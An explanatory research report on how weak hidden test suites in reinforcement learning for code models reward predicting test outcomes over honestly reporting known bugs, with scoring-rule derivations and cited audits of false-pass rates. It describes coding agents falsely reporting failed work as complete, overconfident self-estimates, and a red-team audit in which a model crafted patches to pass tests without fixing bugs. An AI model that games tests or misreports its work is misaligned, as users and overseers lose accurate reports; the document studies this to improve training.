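# How weak test suites penalize code models for honestly reporting real bugs

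## What does it mean to reward a model for saying whether its own code works?

A code model is a language model that writes or repairs computer programs. Developers improve these models largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a program, a computer runs it against a set of tests, and passing earns a reward that makes similar programs more likely in future. Some developers add a second reward for the model's self-assessment, its statement of whether the code it just submitted is correct. The easiest way to check that statement is to use the same tests. This works as long as the tests separate correct programs from broken ones. If a broken program passes, the scoring counts a correct report of the fault as a mistake.

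### Hidden tests

A test pairs an input with the output that a correct program gives for it. Hidden tests are ones that a grader runs on the submitted code but the model cannot see. They are hidden because a model that can read the tests can write a program that returns the expected outputs and does nothing else. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of long software projects, often gives coding agents (models that edit files and run commands on their own over many steps) some public checks. It keeps most of the graded cases hidden so that an agent cannot tune its solution to them.

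*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) defines two common forms of the reward. The conventional, binary reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The other is the fraction of tests the program passes. Unless qualified, "passing" means passing every test.

The tests usually come from existing software projects. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, describe a pipeline that takes a finished change from the code-hosting site GitHub, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, and rewinds the project to its state before the fix. The pipeline keeps the tests if they fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. This screening shows that the tests reject the project's old code, but a model may write different wrong programs, which the screening doesn't cover. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct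 Code* (2026) makes the general point that a model can pass the tests and still be wrong on inputs they leave out.

### Why developers want a second reward

Under a pass-only reward, the message that accompanies the code doesn't affect the score. A program earns the same reward whether the model writes "done" or "this crashes on empty files", so training gives the model no reason to report the crash, even when it is real.

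Users would benefit from that note. Zeng and colleagues ran nine frontier models and labelled a sample of 2,157 final reports. In 52% of the steps that failed hidden grading, the agent had reported the step complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. Such reports carried little information, since steps with one still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% of all steps. The gap was wider for the strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (26% compared with 43%), so the reports are weak evidence but have some value.

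Asking a model to estimate its chance of success, instead of asking for a report, does not solve this problem. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) covers 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. After attempting the tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated its chance of success at 73% on average, but its true success rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% on average, and its true rate was 22%.

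*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent answered that all ten items were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error, because the database lacked a column that the new code needed.

Mistakes of this kind also affect later work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each starting from the code left by the previous one. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from clean code. When the agent received an outside message saying only that verification had failed, and was allowed one round of repair, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. An accurate self-assessment could give a user or a supervising program the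 same information without an outside checker, which is a large part of its appeal.

### Scoring a stated probability

A self-assessment can be a verdict ("correct" or "wrong") or a probability. A verdict is easy to reward because it either matches the test result or doesn't. The usual measure for a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. A model that states 0.9 scores 0.01 if the code passes and 0.81 if it fails. Lower is better, so training subtracts the Brier score from the reward.

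The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose a program really has a 70% chance of passing. Stating 0.7 costs 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. Stating 1.0 costs 0.30, and a noncommittal 0.5 costs 0.25, so the honest figure is the cheapest. If the penalty were the plain difference, without the square, stating 0.7 would cost 0.42 and stating 1.0 would cost 0.30, and exaggeration would pay. A scoring rule is proper when the true probability gets the best expected score; it is strictly proper when no other figure does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper. With *p* for the true probability and *c* for the stated one, its expected value is

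*p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)²

The first term is the luck that no forecaster can remove, and the second disappears only when *c* equals *p*.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced RLCR, a widely used version of this idea for language models that adds a Brier term to the ordinary reward for a correct answer. It includes a proof that the combined reward favors accurate answers and confidence figures that match the real success rate. But the probability in the formula refers to whatever event the scorer records. If the scorer records whether the tests passed, a proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts of whether the tests will pass.

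### Agents that learn to forecast failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained forecasters of this kind on tasks other than code. The main live experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. At every step, the model wrote an action and a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the attempt would succeed. Training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. Here each group was six attempts at one task. Every step was labeled with the final outcome of its attempt, and four variants of a Brier-based reward scored each stated confidence against that label. A control agent was rewarded for writing its confidence in the right format but not for its accuracy.

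Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success, appears to have improved greatly. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and success rate across bands of forecasts, fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. The Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. The control agent's scores hardly changed on either measure, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

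Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, measures whether the agent gives higher confidence to the attempts that will succeed. The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen step from a successful attempt has higher confidence than one from a failed attempt. Guessing scores 0.5. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, a modest gain compared with the calibration figures.

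Hathidara explains the discrepancy and warns against reading too much into the larger numbers. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. The untrained agent's average confidence was 0.475, while the trained agents' averages were between 0.082 and 0.163. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning that success is rare. An agent that wrote 0.057 at every step would have a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943, or about 0.054, which is as good as the weakest trained agent's score.

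Most of the remaining gain came from telling tasks apart. The trained agents recognized sooner which chores they tended to fail, but in ALFWorld they were no better at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same chore. In TextWorld, another text game, they improved somewhat at this in the early steps. A forecast that an agent usually fails a certain type of problem is useful, but it is much less specific than a bug report on a particular program.

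In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) also applied this kind of training to code. They trained the model Qwen3-8B on programming problems and had it state its confidence after each solution. On the LiveCodeBench v5 benchmark, training on correctness alone raised accuracy from 22.8% to 32.0%, but also raised their measure of over-confidence from 0.478 to 0.522. Adding RLCR's Brier term cut the calibration error from 0.393 to 0.231, but accuracy fell to 26.7%. Their own method, which rewards the solution and the confidence statement separately, reached a calibration error of 0.223 and an accuracy of 31.4%. LiveCodeBench counts a solution as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests, so the calibration figures measure how well the model's stated confidence matches its results on those tests.

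The base-rate problem also occurs in code. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) studies a model that judges candidate programs. In the training set, 85% of the programs were unacceptable, so a model rewarded only for its verdict could favor "unacceptable" without testing anything. In a diagnostic run, the training reward rose while accuracy on validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

Designers differ in what they ask the model to forecast, and some don't seem to treat it as a choice. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) prompts the model for its confidence that a solution will pass all tests. *Auto-Fill* (2026), which trains a specialist to write code that fills in missing values, deliberately ties confidence to successful execution rather than to the model's own opinion of its code. *ANTE* (2026) rewards a coding agent for forecasts about its own steps, and a trusted forecast that a check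 will fail earns full credit if it does. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) rewards small models for calling programs correct or buggy.

Judging whether code meets its specification is a different ability from predicting whether the hidden tests will pass. With perfect tests, the two give the same answers and earn the same reward.

### When the tests accept a wrong program

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. For a list of odd length the median is the middle value after sorting; for even length it is the average of the two middle values. The model submits this:

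```python
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the element at position length // 2, where // divides and drops the remainder, and positions count from 0. It correctly returns 3 for [5, 1, 3], but it also returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], whose median is 2.5. The second list is a counterexample, an input for which the program gives the wrong result.

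Now suppose that every hidden test uses a list of odd length, so the function passes them all. The model submitted the code with the verdict "wrong for even lengths", which is true and names the exact condition. The scorer records an error because "wrong" doesn't match "passed". Reporting a probability leads to the same problem. If the model put the chance that its code is correct at 0.05, its Brier score against the test result would be 0.9025, but against the code's actual correctness it would be 0.0025. A model that reported certainty that the function was correct would get a perfect 0 against the test result.

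Adding one even-length test might not help, either. On [1, 2, 2, 3] the function returns 2, which happens to be the median.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar case. An agent had to make sure that certain database indexes existed. Its two tests passed and it reported that all tasks were complete, but whenever a table's key was already composite, the code returned before checking the indexes.

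Three combinations of code and test result matter, and an accurate self-assessment earns its reward in only two of them.

| The code is | The hidden tests | An accurate verdict | Result for the self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | pass | "correct" | matches, earns the reward |
| wrong | fail | "wrong" | matches, earns the reward |
| wrong | pass | "wrong" | mismatch, scored as an error |

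The last row is a false pass, in which the hidden tests accept a wrong program. The table assumes that correct code always passes, which limits the arithmetic to false passes, the errors that punish a correct bug report. Real test suites can also reject correct code. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2024 OpenAI review in which annotators flagged 61.1% of sampled tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark for tests that may reject valid solutions.

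Two rates describe how common false passes are, and they are easy to confuse. The miss rate is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, P(pass | wrong). The false-pass share is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, P(wrong | pass). Take a suite with a miss rate of 25%, and a model that writes 600 correct programs and 400 wrong ones. The suite accepts the 600 and another 100, so the false-pass share is 100 out of 700, or 14%. Give the same suite to a weaker model, or the same model harder problems, so that only 100 programs are correct and 900 are wrong. It now accepts 100 plus 225, and 69% of the accepted programs are wrong. The miss rate is 25% both times. In general, if *a* is the share of programs that are correct and *m* is the miss rate,

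false-pass share = *m*(1 − *a*) / (*a* + *m*(1 − *a*))

A suite's miss rate also depends on which mistakes a model makes. The odd-length median tests accept every program that fails only on even-length lists. But they catch a program that doesn't sort the list, because it returns 1 instead of 3 for [5, 1, 3].

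## Why does a correct bug report lose reward when the tests are weak?

When the tests accept some wrong programs, a model's self-assessment earns the most reward by predicting whether the code will pass, so accurately reporting a bug can earn less. How much less depends on the miss rate and on whether the model can tell which bugs the tests will miss. The formula and proof below come from RLCR. The other derivations and the worked examples are original to this report and assume, as before, that correct code always passes.

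Researchers have already seen correct bug reports count as errors. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compares eight models' verdicts on code with test results from CoderEval, a code-writing benchmark. A manual analysis of the disagreements found a few cases where the model had correctly called the code wrong but the tests had passed it. In the study, this mismatch only lowered the model's score as a judge, but in training it would lower the model's reward.

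### When the self-assessment is a verdict

Suppose the model knows that its program is wrong, and let *m* be the miss rate, the probability that the tests pass a wrong program. The model is rewarded when its verdict matches the test result, so it earns the reward with probability 1 − *m* if it says "wrong" and *m* if it says "correct". With a miss rate of 15%, the honest verdict is rewarded 85% of the time and the false one 15% of the time. The honest verdict earns more reward on average as long as *m* is below 1/2.

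This average covers all wrong programs, but a model may have more information about a particular one. If it correctly predicts that the tests of the median function will use only odd-length lists, it can also predict that the function will pass and that the verdict "wrong" will lose reward every time. This is true even if the tests catch 85% of all wrong programs.

Most self-assessments are less certain. Let *b* be the probability that the model gives to its code being correct. The code passes if it is correct, or if it is wrong and the tests miss the fault:

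P(pass) = *b* + (1 − *b*)*m*

The model does better by answering "correct" whenever the probability that its code passes the tests is above 1/2. With perfect tests, the threshold is *b* = 0.5, as it should be. With a miss rate of 15%, the threshold falls to about 0.41, so a model that gives its code a 45% chance of being correct gains by calling it correct. Once the miss rate reaches 1/2, answering "correct" is never worse, however low *b* is.

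### When the self-assessment is a probability

Under the Brier score, the best report is the probability that the code passes the tests, which the formula above gives. When the model knows the code is wrong, *b* is 0 and the best report is *m*. Reporting 0 gives an average penalty of *m*, because the penalty is 1 whenever the tests accept the program. Reporting *m* gives an average penalty of *m*(1 − *m*), which is lower by *m*².

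At a miss rate of 15%, the honest 0 loses 0.15 in reward and the shaded figure loses 0.1275, so shading reduces the loss by 0.0225. At 60%, the losses are 0.60 and 0.24, and shading reduces the loss by 0.36. A fourfold rise in the miss rate makes the reduction sixteen times larger, so good tests leave only a weak incentive to shade.

Shading is also fairly harmless when the model can adjust only for the overall miss rate, *m*. A reader who knows *m* can undo the distortion by subtracting it from the stated figure and dividing by 1 − *m*. If *m* is 0.15, a stated 0.15 means the code is certainly wrong, and code with a higher estimated chance of being correct always gets a higher number.

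The damage is greater when the model can tell which bugs the tests miss. It then avoids any penalty by stating 1 for wrong programs that will pass and 0 for those that will fail. A model that honestly states 0 for both kinds still incurs an average penalty of *m*. The advantage of predicting the tests therefore grows from *m*² to *m*, or from 0.0225 to 0.15 at a miss rate of 15%. No correction can recover what the model believed, because it states 1 both for correct programs and for wrong programs it knows will pass.

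A different scoring rule would not solve this. As Hathidara notes in deriving the expected reward, every strictly proper rule gives the best expected score when the stated probability equals the probability of the success label. Some rules would penalize the honest report more. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so stating 0 for a program that then passes brings an infinite penalty.

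Tests can also reject correct code. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of software-repair tasks for training agents. They judged the tests for 2,001 tasks and found that 1,091 of those tasks had a test that rejected a reasonable alternative fix. If *r* is the share of correct programs that the tests reject, the best report for code known to be correct drops from 1 to 1 − *r*, while the best report for code known to be wrong stays at *m*, so the gap between them is 1 − *m* − *r*.

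*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, gives the same expression as the factor by which checker errors shrink the learning signal in ordinary pass-or-fail training. This holds if the errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. If the two error rates add up to 1, good and bad code pass equally often, so the best report is the same for both.

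### Why the errors do not average out

Gupta and Joshi distinguish random checker errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error may depend on whether the response is correct, but not on the task or anything else about the response. A systematic error depends on some other property of the response. A model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

A fixed test suite makes systematic errors. If its tests are deterministic, a program that passes once will pass every time. A miss rate of 15% is therefore an average over wrong programs that always pass and others that never do, not the chance that any given wrong program will pass. *Beyond Binary Rewards* makes the related point in a footnote that once the model has given its answer, the outcome of the evaluation is settled, and it is uncertain only because the model has limited information.

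Suppose the model submits the median function 100 times during training and calls it wrong each time. If the tests randomly passed 15% of wrong programs, the model's verdict would match the test result about 85 times, and training would favor that verdict. But a fixed suite of odd-length lists passes the function every time, so the verdict never matches.

GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. Suppose all eight attempts in a group contain the median bug and pass the tests, and the model calls six of them correct and two wrong. A report gets a reward of 1 if it matches the test result and 0 otherwise, so the group average is 0.75. Each accurate report is then 0.75 below the average, and each inaccurate report is 0.25 above it. The tests pass the same bug whenever the task is repeated, so training keeps favoring the inaccurate report.

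*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how predictable such errors are. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and a companion project supplied about 105 extra tests per task. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and flagged the tasks where at least one program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang then trained the model with the original tests as the reward. On the flagged tasks, 45.9% of the programs that earned reward failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

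Failing the extra tests doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because those tests also have faults. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 such cases for the main model and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong code. Even so, a lightweight check before training had largely located the gaps. In the largest cluster of these errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so a model would have to recognize the gap in the tests to predict the passes, because memorizing one program would not be enough.

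Experiments that flip test results at random cannot reproduce this. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) states that its controlled experiments leave out persistent blind spots, and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) states that the overall error rate is a poor guide to how systematic errors affect training.

### How a better model can face a worse incentive

The miss rate can rise even as the test results become more accurate overall. For example, the same tests might grade two batches of 1,000 programs, one from early in training and one from later.

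| | Early batch | Later batch |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 600 | 950 |
| Wrong programs that the tests reject | 340 | 20 |
| Wrong programs that the tests accept | 60 | 30 |
| Share of all programs mislabeled | 6% | 3% |
| Miss rate | 15% | 60% |
| Matches for a model that judges every program accurately | 940 | 970 |
| Matches for a model that always answers "correct" | 660 | 980 |

Although the number of mislabeled programs has fallen by half, the tests now miss 30 of the 50 remaining wrong programs, so an accurate bug report loses its reward 60% of the time instead of 15%. Accurate judgment gets 280 more matches than always answering "correct" in the early batch, but ten fewer in the later one. A developer who tracked only the accurate model's score would see it rise from 940 to 970 and might well conclude that the self-assessment reward was working better.

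The table's figures depend on the assumption that training removes the easily caught bugs first and leaves the subtle ones. There is good reason to expect this, since the model loses its pass reward for a bug only when the tests catch it, but the available evidence bears on it only indirectly. If training instead removed bugs equally whether or not the tests caught them, the miss rate would stay at 15%, and only seven or eight of the 50 wrong programs in the later batch would be false passes.

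Zhang's MBPP runs mildly support the prediction that the tests miss a larger share of wrong programs as training goes on. For the main model, 14.5% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests in the first quarter of a 400-step run and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. That share didn't grow in 800-step runs on two other small models either. But pass rates rose during training, and if the share stays level while more programs pass, the miss rate (the fraction of wrong programs that the tests accept) must be rising. For instance, if the share stays at 15% while the pass rate rises from 50% to 60%, the miss rate rises from 13% to 18%. That increase is in the predicted direction but much smaller than a jump from 15% to 60%.

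In their audit of SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues drew eight attempts per task and counted a passing patch as a false pass only if they could run a counterexample against it. False passes made up between 19% and 36% of the distinct passing patches at every level of difficulty, including the tasks on which all eight attempts passed. On those tasks, every wrong patch in the sample had by definition passed the tests, so every accurate bug report would have lost reward. But grouping tasks by pass rate also puts the weakest tests in the highest group, so comparing the groups can't show what happens as a single model improves.

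Gupta and Joshi report a study that found a larger effect in a checker that works without a reference answer. As the model producing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers the checker rejected fell from 68% to 17%, so its miss rate rose from 32% to 83%. Such a checker has to judge whether an answer looks right, whereas a test suite runs the code, so the result doesn't show that the effect is also large for tests. A direct experiment would measure the miss rate of one fixed suite at several points in training, using a much stronger suite to find wrong code that the fixed one passes.

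### What RLCR rewards

Developers who reward self-assessment usually reward passing as well, and the two rewards interact. RLCR adds them together. With *pass* equal to 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails, and *c* for the stated confidence,

reward = *pass* − (*c* − *pass*)²

The payoffs for a model that is sure either way are as follows.

| Submitted code | Test result | Stated confidence | Reward |
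|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | fail | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | fail | 1 | −1 |
| wrong | pass | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | pass | 1 | 1 |
| repaired | pass | 1 | 1 |

A model that admits a bug earns 0 whether or not the tests catch it. If the tests miss the bug, the model gains a point for passing and loses that point for reporting the bug accurately. If it had claimed that the broken code works, it would have earned 1, the same as for fixing the bug.

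The expected reward shows why, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* proves, RLCR favors both honest confidence and the answer most likely to succeed. With *p* for the probability of passing,

expected reward = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

The second term is zero when *c* equals *p*, leaving *p*², which grows with *p*. The proof in the paper's appendix covers "an arbitrary binary correctness signal", meaning any yes-or-no label used in training. The proof therefore still holds when the label is a test result, and its guarantees then apply to passing the tests.

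Weak tests distort the reward for the code as well as for the report. For example, a model might be able to submit either of two programs. The first has a 70% chance of being correct but a 95% chance of passing, because the tests would probably miss the bug it is most likely to have. The second has an 85% chance of being correct and an 85% chance of passing. If the model states the confidence that maximizes its expected reward for each program, the first earns 0.90 on average and the second 0.72. RLCR therefore gives a higher average reward to the program that is less likely to be correct, as would a reward based only on passing.

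The original experiments largely avoided this problem. The RLCR team found that checker errors in mathematics datasets could make training unstable, and restricted their mathematics problems to ones with numerical answers, which a computer can check almost perfectly. A program can't be checked this way because it has no single number to compare with an answer key.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a reward of this kind as a pair of payoff functions, which set the reward for right and wrong answers at each level of confidence, and an evaluator, which decides whether the answer was right. The paper's analysis explains why RLCR needs the pass term. With a Brier penalty alone, a model could deliberately give a wrong answer, state a confidence near zero and get an almost perfect score. Adding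 a point for correctness removes this incentive, as long as the Brier penalty's weight is at most 1.

That result concerns the payoffs and assumes an accurate evaluator. If developers replace the evaluator with a leaky test suite, even flawless payoffs can reward the wrong report. Raising the weight on the Brier penalty makes the problem worse. At a weight of 2, admitting the bug in a false pass earns −1, so a model that always reported its bugs honestly would do better if its broken code failed the tests.

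### Why a model might not just fix the bug

Under these payoffs, a model that knows about an easy bug should probably repair it, because repaired code with an honest report earns 1. It would then have no known bug left to report. For example, a model that notices the fault in the median function can fix it in a line or two.

Agents nevertheless submit work with defects they have identified. In the long software projects that Zeng and colleagues studied, the agent's final report named specific failing checks or missing features in 26% of the steps that failed the hidden tests. The agent stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. These steps are not false passes, but they show that an agent can identify a defect without repairing it.

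Lack of time explains few of these cases, since agents cited the time budget in only 3% of failed steps. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, gives one example, in which an agent was building a C compiler. Near the end of its budget, the agent saw that 778 of 780 visible tests passed and submitted the work as final despite the two known failures.

In other cases the model discovers the bug too late to fix it. In RLCR, the model gives its answer first, then analyzes what might be wrong with it, then states its confidence. One of the training prompts includes an instruction not to suggest fixes in the analysis. A bug found during the analysis can therefore change only the confidence figure.

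Agents don't always repair a bug they discover late, even when they get another chance. *FeatureArc* (2026) gives coding agents a sequence of features to add to the same project. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, agents didn't notice the earlier error. In the 50 stages where they did notice it, they repaired it in 34 and left it in 16. The objection therefore has some merit, because bugs that an agent knows about but leaves unrepaired are a small minority of all bugs, though an honest report would be most useful for those bugs.

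A counterexample can be easier to find than a correct method. Suppose a program must make a sum from as few coins as possible, and it always takes the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, it makes 6 from three coins (4, 1 and 1), although two 3s would do. The error is easy to see, but fixing it requires a different algorithm, and on harder problems the model may not have one. Often the model only suspects a bug and has no counterexample. If it gives its code a 40% chance of being correct, and the tests miss 60% of incorrect programs, it gets its best expected score by stating a confidence of 0.76, the chance that the code passes.

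The reward can also discourage repair. If the model predicts that the tests will catch a bug, fixing it raises the expected reward. If it predicts with certainty that the tests will miss the bug, its expected reward for leaving the code alone and claiming success is 1. Any rewrite risks breaking something the tests do check. Under RLCR, a repair with a 90% chance of passing earns at most 0.81 on average, even if it removes the bug the model had found.

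## How often do test suites pass wrong code, and can they be repaired?

The miss rates of 15% and 60% in the examples above are illustrative. Published audits of real test suites give figures from below 1% to about 60%, but few of those figures are miss rates. Most audits report the false-pass share, which is the fraction of passing programs that are wrong. Others count the tasks whose tests can be deliberately fooled, but a suite could have such gaps in half its tasks and still produce no false passes if the model's ordinary mistakes never fall into them.

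### Tasks that an attacker can exploit

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 try to pass the tests for 49 coding tasks without solving the problem. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, screened for quality by professional developers. For each task, the model received the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, which is the patch the project's own developers used to fix the bug. It then proposed up to three patches.

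A patch that passes the tests may be a correct fix, so Rajan compared each one with the reference solution. A second model wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and a patch counted as an exploit if its results differed from the reference's on at least one. By this standard, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were exploitable. With a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The tests were the same, so the exploit rate depends on the attacker as much as on the suite.

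Passing patches need to be compared with the reference fix because some of them are correct. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported that 28.6% of tasks were exploitable. The November 2026 version removes three tasks from that count because the only patches that had passed them were the correct fix. When Rajan withheld the reference excerpt from Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched the reference, and the share of exploitable tasks fell to 32.0%. That condition is closer to reinforcement learning, where the model never sees the reference, but it still favors the attacker, who could read tests that a model in training cannot.

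Some of the differences may also be harmless. Counting only differences on an input that the bug report describes gives shares of 8.2% for Sonnet 4, 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5, and 10.2% for Sonnet 5.5 without the excerpt. The sample is narrow too, since all 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

Ordinary models may benefit slightly from these gaps. Rajan found that 134 public submissions to the benchmark passed the 28 tasks exploitable in Sonnet 5.5's first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that difference seems to arise because the exploitable tasks are easier to pass by any means, honest or not. After Rajan pooled three attack runs and adjusted for this, exploitable tasks still had modestly higher pass rates (p = 0.014).

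### Wrong code among ordinary passing programs

Rajan's audit of training data is more relevant to self-assessment, because the tests had already served as the reward. SWE-smith is a collection of repair tasks made by inserting bugs into working projects. Its makers released 5,016 coding-agent attempts they had used to train another model, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan took one attempt per task from 12 projects, left out patches identical to the reference solution, and got a usable comparison for 873 attempts.

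Of those 873 fixes, 169 (19.4%) gave a different answer from the reference on a case that the bug report described. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 against the report and judged 60 to be wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. The 60 wrong fixes give a false-pass share of 6.9% of the 873. In one of them, a registry that should have loaded 589 lexers (programs that split source text into tokens) loaded only 400.

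A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the same evidence without seeing the first verdicts. It confirmed 56 of the 60 and called 32 others wrong, so the share judged wrong is 6.4% if both reviewers have to agree and 10.5% if either is enough. Agreement between the two was moderate, with a kappa of 0.58 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance). A third review of 40 cases agreed with each of the first two on about nine in ten. All three reviewers were models from one company, and no person labeled any of the cases.

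The same procedure found 26 wrong fixes among 485 attempts (5.4%) on R2E-Gym, another public training set, and the second reviewer confirmed 25 of them. Rajan found 9 among 384 (2.3%) on Open-SWE-Traces, a set that Nvidia released in October 2026. In two of those nine, the tests checked only unrelated work that the developers had bundled into the same change, so a patch could earn full reward without fixing the reported bug at all.

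Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) relied on human judgment in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*. They collected all 877 passing patches that three coding tools produced on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed along with the original fix. When the team ran every test file in each project, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. They then used their tool PatchDiff, which has a language model write tests on which a patch and the reference patch give different results. It produced such tests for 260 patches (29.6%).

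They inspected 77 of these 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide the other 51, mostly because the bug report didn't specify what the program should do in the disputed case. Half of the 22 fixed the reported bug but broke something else. To estimate how many passing patches were wrong, they applied the sample's rate to all 260 and added the wrong patches that only the full test run had caught, which gave 11.0%. If every undecided patch were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

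*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. It audited 4,487 passing attempts by frontier models on five benchmarks and refuted 1,545 of them, a false-pass share of 34.4%. For each attempt, one agent broke the task description into separate requirements, looked for requirements that the code might violate, and wrote tests for them. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it and the submitted code failed it. A second agent threw out tests that demanded something the description didn't ask for. Nearly two-thirds of the attempts came from one benchmark, DeepSWE, so the overall figure mostly reflects it. On SWE-bench Verified the false-pass share was 7.6%, not far from PatchDiff's 11%.

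*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) is at the low end of the range. It inserts small bugs into correct programs and has models repair them. It submitted 216 patches that had passed the tests but differed from the original code to the official judge of LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. The judge rejected four, a false-pass share of 1.85%. Experienced programmers checked another 100 passing patches and found no errors. The suggested explanation is that a repair starts from a nearly correct program, so the tests have less to catch. The four rejected patches changed more code than necessary on average, which is consistent with that explanation, but four cases are weak evidence. For programs that models write from scratch, the same paper cites a false-pass share of 6.5% in a sample of 101 from LiveCodeBench.

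### Why the figures disagree

Part of the spread comes from comparing deliberate attacks with ordinary mistakes. On SWE-bench Verified alone, a strong attacker can get wrong code past the tests on 57.8% of the sampled tasks, while the figures for ordinary mistakes are 11.0% and 7.6%. Those are lower because an agent that is trying to fix the bug usually either fixes it or fails the tests.

It is harder to estimate how often passing code is wrong on DeepSWE, because two audits of ordinary attempts found rates that differ by a factor of almost 50. Yao and colleagues refuted 43.5% of passing attempts. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong.

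The intermediate steps of Rajan's audit suggest why the two audits' results differ. Of the 1,344 patches, 542 (40%) gave a different answer from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions, which is close to the share that Yao and colleagues refuted. Rajan then had two models screen those differences, and they agreed that 47 patches were wrong. A stricter review confirmed 12 of the 47, found 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan describes the 12 as a lower bound. The audits covered different models and attempts, so the two shares could be close by chance. But it looks as though the auditors would mostly agree on how often the code departs from the reference, and disagree on how often a departure is a bug. Neither audit had people label the DeepSWE cases.

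Human review might not settle whether a patch is correct. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, describes an experiment in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five independent judgments for each. All five agreed on only 118. This is a problem for a correctness judge, because in some cases there may be no settled answer for an honest self-assessment to report.

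As the earlier arithmetic showed, the same suite also gives a higher false-pass share for a weaker model, because fewer of its programs are correct. Comparing suites, or working out what a self-assessment reward favors, therefore requires the miss rate.

### Estimating the miss rate

The miss rate requires a count of all wrong programs, including those that the tests caught. Yao and colleagues report how many attempts failed each benchmark's tests, which is enough for a rough estimate. If every failed attempt was wrong, the miss rate is the number of refuted attempts divided by the total of failed and refuted attempts. They don't give the last column below, but it follows from their counts.

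| Benchmark | Attempts that failed | Attempts that passed | Passing attempts refuted | False-pass share | Implied miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 195 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 30 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 711 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 3,388 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 51 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |

The false-pass share varies sevenfold across the benchmarks, while the implied miss rate stays between 23% and 27%. On these figures, the tests for SWE-Marathon are no more likely to pass a wrong program than those for SWE-bench Verified. Agents solve far fewer of the SWE-Marathon tasks, so wrong programs make up a larger share of those that pass.

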